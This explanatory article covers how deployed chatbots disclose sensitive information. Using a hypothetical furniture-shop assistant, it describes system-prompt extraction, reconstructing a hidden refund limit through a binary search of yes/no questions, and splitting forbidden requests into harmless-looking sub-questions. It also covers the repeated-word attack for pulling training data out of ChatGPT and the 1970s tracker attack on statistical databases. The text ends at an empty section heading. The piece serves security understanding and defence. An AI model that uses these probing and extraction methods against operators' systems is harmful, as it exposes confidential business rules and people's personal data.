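# Sensitive information disclosure through conversational probing of chatbots

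## What does a deployed chatbot hold that its users are not meant to see?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots on company websites now run on a large language model (LLM), a statistical model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The organisation that deploys the chatbot, called its operator, usually rents a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or downloads one, rather than building its own. The operator then writes instructions for the model and connects it to the organisation's documents and databases.

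A deployed chatbot needs information that its operator would not publish, such as internal rules, descriptions of the software it can call, and customer records. Users can often extract some of this information by talking to the chatbot. Security specialists call the problem sensitive information disclosure, after a category in the list of LLM risks published by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The problem is common. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots that people configure inside ChatGPT) were vulnerable to extraction of their instructions.

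A hypothetical furniture shop runs a support assistant on its website. The assistant's system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model, is placed before every conversation. It includes instructions to be polite and permission to promise refunds of up to £200 without consulting staff. It also contains the host name of the order service, orders-db2, because a developer once pasted in a note about what to do when that server is down. The last line is an instruction to keep the refund limit and the host name confidential. The assistant has one tool, a function called lookup_order, which takes an order number and returns the customer's name, address, items and delivery date. It can also search the staff handbook.

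*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, gives the example of a bank chatbot whose hidden instructions cover internal API routes (the addresses the bank's programs use to call one another), the access rights of each role, and the rules for actions on an account.

### From a customer's message to the model's input

Suppose a customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks what the shop can do. The shop's application combines this message with everything else the model will need into one text, called the context, and sends it to the model. The customer sees only their own messages and the replies, and the rest is the hidden context.

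The system prompt normally comes at or near the start, together with the tool schemas. A tool schema describes a function the model can call. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, it consists of a name, a plain-text description and a specification of the parameters. When an operator sends schemas with a request, Anthropic's service combines them with the operator's own instructions and some configuration text into a single system prompt, so the refund rule and the description of lookup_order end up in the same block. Anthropic advises operators to write very detailed descriptions, with at least three or four sentences per tool. These should cover when to use the tool, when not to, and what it does not return. This detail helps the model call tools accurately, but it also means that a schema can contain a fair amount of information about how a company's systems work.

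The handbook, by contrast, reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant passages from a document store and adds them to the context before the model answers. As *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on tool-using AI systems, outlines it, a retriever converts the query into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), searches an index for the chunks of text with the nearest embeddings, and appends those chunks to the context. A question about a cracked leg would bring in the handbook's passage on transit damage, along with anything else in the same chunk, such as the sum the shop reclaims from its courier. The search ranks text by its similarity to the question, so someone has to build a separate check for whether a customer should read it.

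The chatbot also holds the earlier turns of the conversation, which the application resends with every new message. Some applications add stored memory, which is notes saved from a customer's previous visits. As a result, the model usually receives the same system prompt with the fortieth question in a chat as with the first.

OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which its downloadable gpt-oss models require, includes a worked example. The operator's only instruction is to use a friendly tone. After it come the definitions of three functions, one for the user's location and two for the weather, and then the user's question about the weather in San Francisco. The application combines all of this into a single string, with short markers showing where each message begins and who it is from, and converts the string into tokens. The model first produces a call to a weather function with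 the city filled in. The application runs the function, adds the result (20 degrees and sunny) to the end of the string, and passes the whole string back to the model, which can now answer. Tools elsewhere work in much the same way. Anthropic explains that when the operator defines a tool, the model only returns a structured call, and the operator's application executes it.

In the example of the customer with the cracked table, the model may call lookup_order, which adds a name, an address and a delivery date to the context before the customer sees any reply.

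Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's format puts this text in a separate channel from the reply, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells operators not to show it to users, partly because it can reveal rules from the operator's instructions. If the model reasons that £180 is below the £200 limit, the limit appears in both the hidden instructions and the hidden reasoning.

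### Weights, context and connected systems

*Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to supply models with information, distinguishes between knowledge stored in the model, knowledge provided in the prompt, and evidence retrieved when the model answers. For questions of secrecy, it is more useful to distinguish between the weights, the context, and the systems that the model can query, because the prompt and retrieved passages are both in the context by the time the model answers.

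The model weights are the numbers fixed in training, and they contain whatever the model has memorised from its training data. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that updating this memorised information by retraining is expensive. The furniture shop rented its model, so the shop's refund ceiling is not in the weights. If the shop had trained the model further on old support chats, the weights might contain pieces of those chats.

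Text in the context does not change the model's weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes how the model encodes the text into activations as it reads. In a transformer (the architecture behind most LLMs), these are vectors cached for use with later tokens. The model can then use facts from the text to answer a new question. An operator can change the refund ceiling by editing one line, and the next conversation will use the new figure.

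The order database and the full handbook are in neither place. The model can reach them through the application, and their contents enter the context only when a question calls for them, so the customer's own words help decide what the context contains. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, Google's guidance for people who build apps, points out that nobody can trick a model into leaking a database it has no access to. But if lookup_order returns any order to anyone who supplies a number, every order in the database could enter the context.

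| Sensitive item | In the furniture shop | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Business rules | The £200 refund ceiling | Context, in the system prompt |
| Internal host names and software versions | orders-db2 | Context, in the system prompt; elsewhere also in tool schemas or in error messages that a tool returns |
| Credentials | None, if the developers were careful | Outside the model, in the application's settings; in the context if someone wrote them into a prompt or schema |
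| Tool names and parameters | lookup_order and its order number | Context, in the tool schema |
| Internal documents | The staff handbook | A document store the model can query; single passages enter the context after a search |
| Other people's records | Other customers' orders | A database the model can query; a record enters the context after a lookup |
| Memorised training text | Nothing from the shop itself | Weights |

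The row on credentials is partly about incompetence, but SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a page from a company that trains developers in security, lists a scenario in which a system prompt or tool definition contains an API key (a password that one program uses to log in to another). In another scenario, closer to the refund ceiling, a prompt contains the code for a premium tier of customers and the name of the agent that serves them.

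A user cannot tell from a reply which of these places it came from. When asked about refunds, the assistant may give the shop's refund ceiling or a policy typical of retailers in its training text. Augenstein notes that models often ignore the context they are given when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The reply may also be a confabulation, a fluent statement that matches nothing in either place.

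### No access check inside the context

When a customer opens an order page on an ordinary website, the server checks that the login matches the order before sending the page. If it doesn't match, the data never leaves the server. The assistant's context has no such check. The refund ceiling and the customer's question are parts of one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its reply from all of it.

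Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library for running models, says that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens." The markers that separate the operator's text from the user's are conventions that each model learns in training, and two models fine-tuned from the same base model can use different ones. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) adds that the architecture has no built-in way to assign different levels of trust to different parts of the input, and attributes this to models being optimised for language and not for security isolation. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models do not enforce any security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

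Developers do train models to give some parts more authority than others. OpenAI's format ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The operator's prompt takes the developer's place, so an operator's instruction should prevail over a customer's contrary one. But models may not rely on the markers to tell the parts apart. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, trained to recognise which marker surrounds a piece of text. In a conversation about gardening, the probes identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct markers, 83% with the markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as the user's. The results depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.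 That case study covers one conversation and one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers report a similar pattern in other models.

Even if the ranking worked perfectly, it would only determine which of two conflicting instructions prevails, and a customer who asks whether £180 would be a problem has given no instruction. The line about confidentiality is one more sentence in the context, so the secret is safe only if the model applies that sentence correctly in every reply, including replies to questions its writer didn't anticipate. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends such restrictions as a partial measure but warns that models may not always follow them. Business rules pose a further problem because the assistant has to apply them, and each decision it announces reveals something about the refund ceiling.

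The application can run its own checks on text before it goes to the model and on the reply before the user sees it. For instance, ordinary code can display the reply and withhold the model's reasoning. But that code sorts text only by channel, so it would still display a reply that mentions an internal name such as orders-db2.

### Conversational probing

Conversational probing means asking questions through the ordinary chat interface and combining the answers to learn facts that the operator meant to withhold. A customer who finds that the assistant settles a £150 claim on the spot but passes a £250 claim to a colleague knows that its approval limit lies between the two, without asking for the limit. The person probing may be a competitor, a fraudster or a customer who wants a bigger refund.

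The threat model in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who can send any message and read the response, but cannot alter the system instructions, read the server's memory or intercept what the tools return. The paper counts partial instructions and "reconstructable fragments" as breaches of confidentiality, along with complete copies. This is the right standard for probing, because an attacker can piece a secret together from several replies.

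Probing a chatbot differs from breaking into the server, where an intruder exploits a software flaw in the order service and reads the database without going through the chatbot. It also differs from a user pasting secrets into a chatbot. In that case, the information goes from the user to the operator or the model's developer, and the user or their employer bears the loss. OWASP warns about this too, and its references include an article on a leak at Samsung through ChatGPT.

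The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* defines the term as using crafted text to make a model ignore its intended instructions, and calls it indirect when the text is hidden in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's software approves it. That applicant never talks to the system and may learn nothing from it, whereas someone who probes a chatbot plants no text and works entirely from its replies.

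Direct injection, where the attacker types the crafted text into the chat, is harder to distinguish from probing because both use the same input box and often have the same goal. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* treats the leak of a system prompt as an outcome of prompt injection without further distinction. In practice, a direct injection tries to override the operator's instructions, while a probing question can extract information without overriding any of them. The furniture shop's assistant, for example, could follow its refund policy exactly and still reveal the ceiling.

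## How does this differ from training-data leakage, and how does OWASP classify the two?

A chatbot can also reveal text that its operator never supplied. Suppose a model memorised a stranger's phone number from a web page during training. The furniture shop's assistant could include that number in a reply, although it appears nowhere in the shop's system prompt, handbook or order database. Researchers call this training-data leakage. OWASP puts it in the same category as many leaks from the context, and the two look the same to the customer. They are different problems for the shop, because it can rewrite its system prompt in a minute but cannot change the weights of a model it rents.

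### How a model memorises text

In training, a model predicts each token in a passage, and a program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual token more probable. This mostly teaches the model general patterns of language. But if the same passage appears often enough, the model may learn to predict every token in it with near certainty, and it can then reproduce the passage when someone supplies the opening words. A distinctive opening helps because few other passages begin the same way. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that models memorise some of their training data but far from all of it.

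*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises work by Carlini and colleagues, who found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research on multilingual models in which, among similar languages, those with less training text tended to show more memorisation.

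The usual test, according to *Extracting books from production language models*, takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly. A match that long is strong evidence of memorization because the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99% will produce all 50 about 60% of the time. At 90% per token, it will succeed about one time in 200, and at 50%, less than one time in a quadrillion. A short fact is weaker evidence of its source. If the shop's assistant gives £200 as its refund limit, the figure may come from its prompt, but a model could also guess such a round number.

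Even a long exact match does not prove that a model memorized the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reproduces an example in which ChatGPT exactly repeats both a quotation from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which was probably in its training data, and a piece of original prose, which was not. The task was to repeat text, so the model could copy both passages from its context without having memorized either. The paper warns that the same mistake occurs in more realistic tests. It recommends comparing the probabilities the model assigns to known or suspected training passages with those it assigns to similar passages from outside the training data, because a high success rate on training text alone does not show memorization.

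### Extraction from 2021 to 2026

In the extraction attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2021, they had a model generate a large amount of text, sometimes prompting it with snippets from the internet. They then ranked the samples by how likely each was to come from the training data, a kind of test called membership inference. Some of the rankings used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A memorised passage has unusually low perplexity, and comparing it with a second score helps to exclude text that any model would predict easily. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that the attack recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive.

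These methods did not work well on ChatGPT, because OpenAI had trained it further to hold a conversation, so it answered prompts that an older model would have continued. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking the chatbot to repeat a single word forever. They wanted to make it go back to continuing web text, as it had before the further training. It repeated the word several hundred times and then produced other text. Much of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from its original training data. By running the request many times, the researchers could collect many candidates to check.

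The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which has a chapter on the attack, reports that ChatGPT emitted training data 150 times more often under attack than in normal use. The thesis calls this the first large-scale extraction of training data from a production system whose model had received this further training, and concludes that such training does not reliably stop a model from reproducing what it has memorised.

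Later work has recovered much longer texts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) have memorised certain copyrighted books so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct nearly the whole book. Developers of commercial chatbots have tried to make their models refuse requests for memorised text, but *Extracting books from production language models* finds that extraction remains a risk. It also notes that memorised text keeps coming up in copyright lawsuits.

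It is hard to say how much of this would happen in ordinary use. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* points out that most evaluations query the model once and take the most probable token at every step. A deployed chatbot usually picks among the probable tokens with some randomness, and its users can ask again.

### What the operator can fix

Nasr and colleagues extracted training data through chat messages that any customer could have typed, so the use of chat does not distinguish training-data leakage from conversational probing. The two differ in where the disclosed information was when the model replied.

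| | Disclosure from the hidden context | Training-data leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fact sits | The context, sometimes after a search or a lookup | The model weights |
| How current it is | As current as the operator's prompt and databases | No newer than the end of training |
| Whose data it is | The operator's, its staff's or its customers' | Anyone's whose text was in the training data |
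| Where it can leak | The operator's own chatbot | Every application that uses the same model |
| Who can fix it | The operator | Mainly whoever trained the model |
| How | Edit the context, change permissions, replace credentials | Retrain without the text, filter it from the output, or apply unlearning (further training meant to remove particular material) |

Current information is usually more useful to an attacker. An order that lookup_order returns shows where a parcel is going this week, while a phone number the model memorised from a web page may have belonged to someone else for years.

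Extraction from the weights also takes a different kind of effort. In the standard test, the tester already has half of the passage, while older attacks generate text in bulk and check what it contains. Both are poorly suited to finding a specific fact about a specific company, whereas someone who wants to know whether a shop will refund £180 can ask its chatbot.

The operator's remedy depends on the type of secret. If the shop deletes orders-db2 from its prompt, later conversations will not include the name, but anyone who has already seen it still knows it. A password is easier to deal with because the shop can replace it and make the leaked one useless. If lookup_order returns other customers' orders, the shop has to change what the function returns and to whom, but it cannot make a home address secret again once it has been disclosed.

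If the model reveals a memorised phone number, the shop can complain to the developer, switch to another model or filter the replies. Filtering is easier for the shop's own secrets, because it can search for its refund ceiling and host names but has no list of the private details in the developer's training data. A general filter could block everything that looks like a phone number, but it would need an exception for the shop's own delivery desk. The developer is in a better position to act, though retraining is expensive, as Augenstein notes.

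### Cases that fall between the two

A company can put its own secrets into a model's weights by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts. Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes a model on three years of support chats. If the assistant later recites a customer's complaint, this counts as training-data leakage because the complaint is stored in the weights. In most other respects it resembles a leak from the context, since the data belongs to the shop's customers, the shop chose to use it, and the shop has to fix the leak.

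*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studied this situation in diffusion language models, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text, whereas most chatbots write from left to right. The researchers had no access to the models' original training data, so they induced memorisation by fine-tuning and then tried to extract the fine-tuning texts. They used three fine-tuning methods. The first updated all the weights. The second, called LoRA, trained a small set of additional matrices and left the original model unchanged, and the researchers consider it the most likely method in commercial use. The third trained the model to predict both the prompt and the response in each pair, which let the researchers test whether someone who knows a response can recover the private prompt behind it. In the shop's case, that might mean starting from a standard apology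 and working back to the complaint. The gap-filling attack does not carry over directly to ordinary chatbots, but the same fine-tuning methods are used on both kinds of model.

LoRA has a practical advantage here because the shop could discard the additional matrices, keep the original model and train again without the sensitive chats. But while the chats remain in the weights, the shop cannot set permissions on them the way it can on its order database, because every customer of a fine-tuned assistant uses the same weights.

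A second awkward case is a system prompt that leaks and then enters the training data of a later model. The reference list of OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* links to two public collections of leaked prompts, and a developer who gathers text from the web may well pick up such a collection. Repetition encourages memorisation, so a model is more likely to memorise a famous chatbot's prompt that many sites have copied than a furniture shop's. The same sentences could then be in both the model's context and its weights. If the operator rewrites the prompt, the model may still be able to recite the old version. An extracted prompt that looks current may be out of date or belong to a different product. A tester can check by planting a made-up string in the live prompt and seeing whether the extracted text includes it.

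A chatbot can also disclose facts about the model itself. A developer may train a model to state its name and who made it, but the shop may prefer to keep its assistant's supplier secret and may have written a prompt that gives the assistant a different name. If the assistant names its developer anyway, it reveals a business secret that the shop never put into the context. The prompt has no line to delete, but the shop can add an instruction not to mention the developer, or filter the name. The answer may also be wrong, since a model trained on other chatbots' conversations can pick up their names. Some applications do state the model's name in the system prompt, and then the reply alone doesn't show whether the name came from the prompt or from training.

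For these mixed cases, it is more useful to ask separately where the fact is stored and who can remove it. With fine-tuning, the fact is stored in the model's weights, and the operator can remove it.

### OWASP's 2025 entries

The first OWASP list, in 2023, ranked sensitive information disclosure sixth among LLM application risks. The 2025 list moved it to second, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported, and numbered it LLM02:2025. According to that entry, sensitive information "can affect both the LLM and its application context", so the category covers memorised text and the operator's own data.

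Four of the twelve measures that OWASP lists concern training, wholly or in part: cleaning user data before it enters training, training on data that stays in many separate places, adding noise that hides individual records, and letting users opt out of having their data used. OWASP's reading list also includes a *Wired* article on the repeated-word attack. An operator that rents its model will find other measures more useful, such as giving access only to the data a task needs and restricting the outside sources the model can reach.

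In one of the entry's three attack scenarios, a user receives a reply containing another user's personal data, which OWASP attributes to inadequate sanitisation. The data could have come from old conversations used in training or from a record the application fetched seconds earlier, but this distinction is lost because the entry combines the two faults. The shop would have to find out which source was responsible before it could fix anything.

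System prompts had a separate entry, LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. Its other examples are the type of database behind a tool, the rules for filtering requests, and the powers of an administrator account. OWASP also says that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret. It argues that even without seeing the exact wording, attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of the restrictions by using the application and watching the results. This describes conversational probing fairly well, although the entry is named after the narrower problem of prompt leakage.

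The 2025 entry fitted the rest of the hidden context less well. A passage from the staff handbook, for example, is not part of the system prompt. Tool schemas are a borderline case, since at least one service, Anthropic's, merges them into the system prompt.

### The August 2026 edition

The current OWASP edition, dated 3 August 2026, still ranks sensitive information disclosure second, behind prompt injection (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the entry, LLM02:2026, as covering any LLM-based system that exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The entry still covers both training-data leakage and disclosure through conversational probing. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists memorised training data, leaked RAG passages and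 timing side channels under it. In a timing side channel, an attacker learns something from the system's response time.

System Prompt Leakage has become LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. Invicti, which sells security testing, says in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the new entry covers tool schemas, retrieved policy text, developers' instructions and anything else in the context that the user does not see. SecureFlag says the fault occurs when an attacker has "extracted, inferred, or reconstructed" this material. The last two verbs cover probing, since a customer can work out the refund limit from the assistant's decisions without seeing the prompt.

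SecureFlag adds that exposure becomes a security matter when the context contains or reveals something that materially helps an attacker, such as a secret, a policy rule or a tool definition. The shop's instruction to be polite would not count. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, reads the entry as covering reconnaissance, in which someone plans an attack by asking what tools an assistant has, which roles exist and what it will refuse. Meiri works for Akamai, which is about to sell a detector for such questions, but his reading agrees with SecureFlag's description.

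The edition also adds incident data to the ranking, which previously relied on practitioners' votes. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. About 86% of the incidents (6,639) had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project leaders chose this split so that a single noisy year of data would not override the voters' judgement, but the data can still move an entry when it differs greatly from the vote.

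Prompt injection's rank depends heavily on how votes and incident counts are weighted. The voters put it first, but on incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. According to Invicti, OWASP's explanation is that companies defend against prompt injection so hard that few clean cases become public. This may be right, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if successful attacks were rare for some other reason or if the victims never noticed.

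The practitioner vote and the recorded incidents agree better on sensitive information disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the two correspond closely for this entry, and Invicti calls it the one entry where they fully agree. But Invicti also writes, on the same page, that they agree most clearly on excessive agency (giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs). Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity names excessive agency too, in a press release by OWASP (2026). Whichever entry matches most closely, disclosure ranks as a serious problem in both the vote and the incidents.

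That ranking is weak evidence about conversational probing because LLM02 covers leaks from the weights, leaks from the context, and secrets that users paste in themselves. Infosecurity Magazine gives accidental input by users as the typical cause, and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also lists pasted data that later escapes through sharing or logs. The record probably misses many cases of probing too. Vulnerability databases mainly collect software flaws, and a shop whose assistant revealed its refund limit might never find out, and would have little reason to report it if it did.

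### Where the furniture shop's disclosures fall

| What a customer learns | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| The £200 refund ceiling | LLM07 | LLM08 |
| The host name orders-db2 | LLM07 | LLM08 |
| An API key, if a developer had pasted one into the prompt | LLM07 and LLM02 | LLM08 and LLM02 |
| The name and parameter of lookup_order | LLM07, if the schema counts as part of the system prompt | LLM08 |
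| The sum the shop reclaims from its courier, from the handbook | LLM02 | LLM02 and LLM08 |
| Another customer's address, from a lookup | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| An old support chat, from a fine-tuned model | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| A stranger's phone number, memorised in training | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| A refund ceiling that the model made up | LLM09, Misinformation | LLM07, Misinformation |

OWASP's category numbers change between editions, so they are only safe to use with the year. LLM07 was System Prompt Leakage in 2025 and is now Misinformation, while LLM08 used to be Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covered faults in RAG systems. Cyber Security News mistakenly lists Hidden Context Exposure as LLM09, whereas Invicti, ReversingLabs and SC Media all list it as LLM08.

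Several rows belong to two entries because OWASP defines LLM02 by the sensitivity of what leaks and LLM08 by the part of the system it leaks from. An API key in a system prompt fits both, and Invicti confirms that credentials in the context count as sensitive information disclosure in their own right. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a software vendor's guide, includes "system context" among the things that can leak under LLM02. On that reading, even the refund ceiling could go in either entry.

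Other entries describe how a leak came about. If someone extracted the key with a crafted instruction, the incident also falls under LLM01, prompt injection. If lookup_order returns any order to anyone who has its number, the assistant has wider permissions than its job requires, which is part of excessive agency, LLM03. A handbook passage that reaches the wrong reader because the search never checked permissions could go under LLM09:2026, the current number for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. A security team that files each incident under a single number will therefore get different totals depending on whether it sorts by what data was lost, where it was kept or how it leaked.

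## Why does a series of questions reveal what one question does not?

Each time the furniture shop's assistant settles a claim or passes it to a colleague, it reveals a little about its £200 refund ceiling. One answer is consistent with many possible ceilings, but a customer who asks about enough different sums can work out the exact figure.

### Finding the refund ceiling

If a customer assumes that the ceiling is a multiple of £10 and no more than £1,000, there are 100 possible values. A truthful yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list, so the customer needs log₂(100) answers, or about 6.6, which rounds up to seven questions. In information theory terms, the ceiling contains about 6.6 bits of information, and each answer supplies at most one bit.

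If the customer asks each time whether the assistant can refund a particular sum on the spot, the search might go like this:

| Sum | Answer | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| £510 | No | £10 to £500 (50 values) |
| £260 | No | £10 to £250 (25 values) |
| £130 | Yes | £130 to £250 (13 values) |
| £190 | Yes | £190 to £250 (7 values) |
| £220 | No | £190 to £210 (3 values) |
| £200 | Yes | £200 or £210 |
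| £210 | No | £200 |

Companies tend to choose round numbers, so a real search could be shorter. If the only plausible ceilings are £100, £150, £200, £250 and £500, three answers are enough to identify the right one.

The assistant may also misapply its own rule. If one answer in ten is wrong, all seven will be right only 48% of the time. Each answer then carries 1 − H(0.1) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures the uncertainty the errors add. H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each answer carries about 0.53 bits. Dividing 6.6 bits by 0.53 gives a theoretical minimum of about 13 answers for a reliable result.

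Simple methods need more than the minimum number of questions. A customer who asks each of the seven questions three times and takes the majority answer will find the right ceiling 82% of the time, using 21 questions. Asking each one five times raises this to 94%, using 35 questions. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Within one chat they probably aren't, because the model's earlier answer is still in its context and it may repeat that answer, so separate chats would work better.

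A filter that searches the assistant's replies for "£200" would find nothing in this conversation, because the assistant says only that it can refund the sum or that it will pass the claim to a colleague. The customer types the figure once, in the sixth question, which is unremarkable because customers often mention sums of money. If the assistant did repeat the sum in each reply, the filter would reveal the figure the shop wants to protect by blocking the reply about £200 and letting through the ones about £190 and £210.

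### Splitting a forbidden question

An assistant can refuse a direct request for the ceiling because the request is easy to recognise. The seven questions listed in the table are harder to object to, since a customer with a broken table might ask any of them. A filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect a pattern across messages.

The model is better placed because it also receives the earlier turns, but it is less clear how much models use them when deciding whether to refuse. Attacks on safety rules provide some indirect evidence. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) describes work by Priyanshu and Vijay, who broke harmful requests into innocuous-looking sub-questions. This was significantly more successful than using single prompts on models including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so those models must have judged the sub-questions too separately. However,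 that work concerns harmful content, and a model is much less likely to be cautious about a refund ceiling.

Most research on attacks over several turns has the same focus, but *PrivDrift* (2026) examines whether a model will repeat sensitive information that a user supplied earlier in the conversation.

In long conversations, many applications replace older turns with a summary to save space, which can lose details. The test assistant that Das and colleagues built keeps the five latest exchanges word for word and summarises the rest. If the furniture shop's assistant did the same, it would have only a summary of the first question when the customer asked the seventh. The summary might record that the customer had asked about refunds but omit the amount.

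### The tracker attack

Database researchers faced this problem in the 1970s. In *Data Security*, Denning and Denning distinguish access controls, which determine who may read which data, from inference controls, which are meant to stop people from deducing confidential facts by combining the answers to a carefully designed series of queries. They had in mind statistical databases, such as a census or a set of medical records, where researchers may ask about groups but not individuals.

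An obvious rule for such a database is to refuse questions about very small groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this rule almost always fails. Its example is a database of 12 employees at an imaginary university college. The database reports how many people fit a description and the total of their salaries, but gives no answer if the description fits fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, anyone could work out one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12.

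A questioner wants to know the salary of an employee called Dodd, and knows that she is the only female computer science professor. The database blocks requests for the total salary of female computer science professors. But it will report that the five women earn a total of $90,000, and that the four women who are not computer science professors earn a total of $75,000. So Dodd earns $15,000. The description of the four women is called a tracker, because it helps the questioner track down facts about Dodd.

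This tracker works only for Dodd, but a general tracker works for anyone in the database. Here the description "male" can serve as a general tracker. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is either male or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000, and then for the total salary of all the women, which is $90,000. Together, these totals count Dodd's salary twice and everyone else's once. The questioner then adds the men's total to the women's to get the total payroll, $194,000. Subtracting the payroll from the first two totals leaves Dodd's salary, and $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 is again $15,000.

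Raising the minimum group size does not help much. In a database of n people with a minimum group size of k, any description that fits between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker, so one can exist until the minimum reaches a quarter of the database. Denning and colleagues extend the method to a third with a pair of descriptions. A higher minimum would forbid most of the questions that make the database useful and might still not protect the records. Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer found that ten or fewer characteristics could identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients in a medical database. Someone who knows ten characteristics of a patient can find an individual tracker within 1,024 queries.

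The paper concludes that a database cannot keep its records completely secret and also give exact statistics about any group the questioner chooses. Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that this is because even harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the data behind them.

### Query auditing

Access controls do not prevent a tracker attack because they check each request separately. *Secure Databases* (1979), by Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, criticizes such mechanisms for having "no notion of a history of information already given out." Query auditing adds that history by keeping a log of the system's answers. The system refuses a new query if the answer, combined with the log, would reveal a protected value. After reporting the total for the five women, it would refuse to give the total for the four.

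A refusal can also reveal the secret. Suppose a database reports the highest salary in a group. It reports that the highest among Ann, Bob and Carol is £40,000, and someone then asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If both earn less than £40,000, the answer would show that Carol earns £40,000, so the system refuses. But if Ann or Bob earned £40,000, the system could have answered safely, so the refusal reveals Carol's salary.

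The auditor can avoid this by deciding from the questions alone, but then it has to refuse more often. It also has to identify who is asking. Two people who each ask half of the questions can combine their answers later, and so can one person with two accounts.

### What carries over to chatbots

The shop's confidentiality instruction has the same weakness as the minimum group size. It blocks the direct question but permits answers from which anyone can calculate the secret. Secrecy also conflicts with usefulness in both cases. The shop can't keep its refund ceiling secret if its assistant applies the ceiling exactly for anyone who asks. Denning and colleagues suggest adding unknown errors to the data or the answers, and the shop could similarly pass some claims under £200 to its staff at random. A 10% error rate raises the theoretical minimum from 7 questions to 13, so this would slow the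 customer down a little, but it would also annoy people with valid claims.

The tracker attack applies directly to a chatbot that reports statistics, because the language model only makes the queries easier to type. If the shop gave its managers an assistant that could look up total pay for any group of employees, a manager could find a colleague's salary by asking for a group's total with and without that colleague and subtracting.

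In other respects a chatbot is harder to attack. The database gives exact answers, and Denning and colleagues assume that nobody changes the records during the attack. A chatbot can make mistakes or confabulate, and the shop may change its limit halfway through the search. But a chatbot may also volunteer information, which the database never does. It might explain that a £250 claim is too high because the limit is £200, which would save the customer six questions.

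Auditing is much harder to apply to chatbots. A program can calculate what a log of counts and totals reveals because every query has an exact meaning. A shop cannot do this for a conversation in English, so the closest equivalent is a monitor that reads the whole conversation and estimates what the customer is trying to find out.

### Confirmations, corrections and refusals

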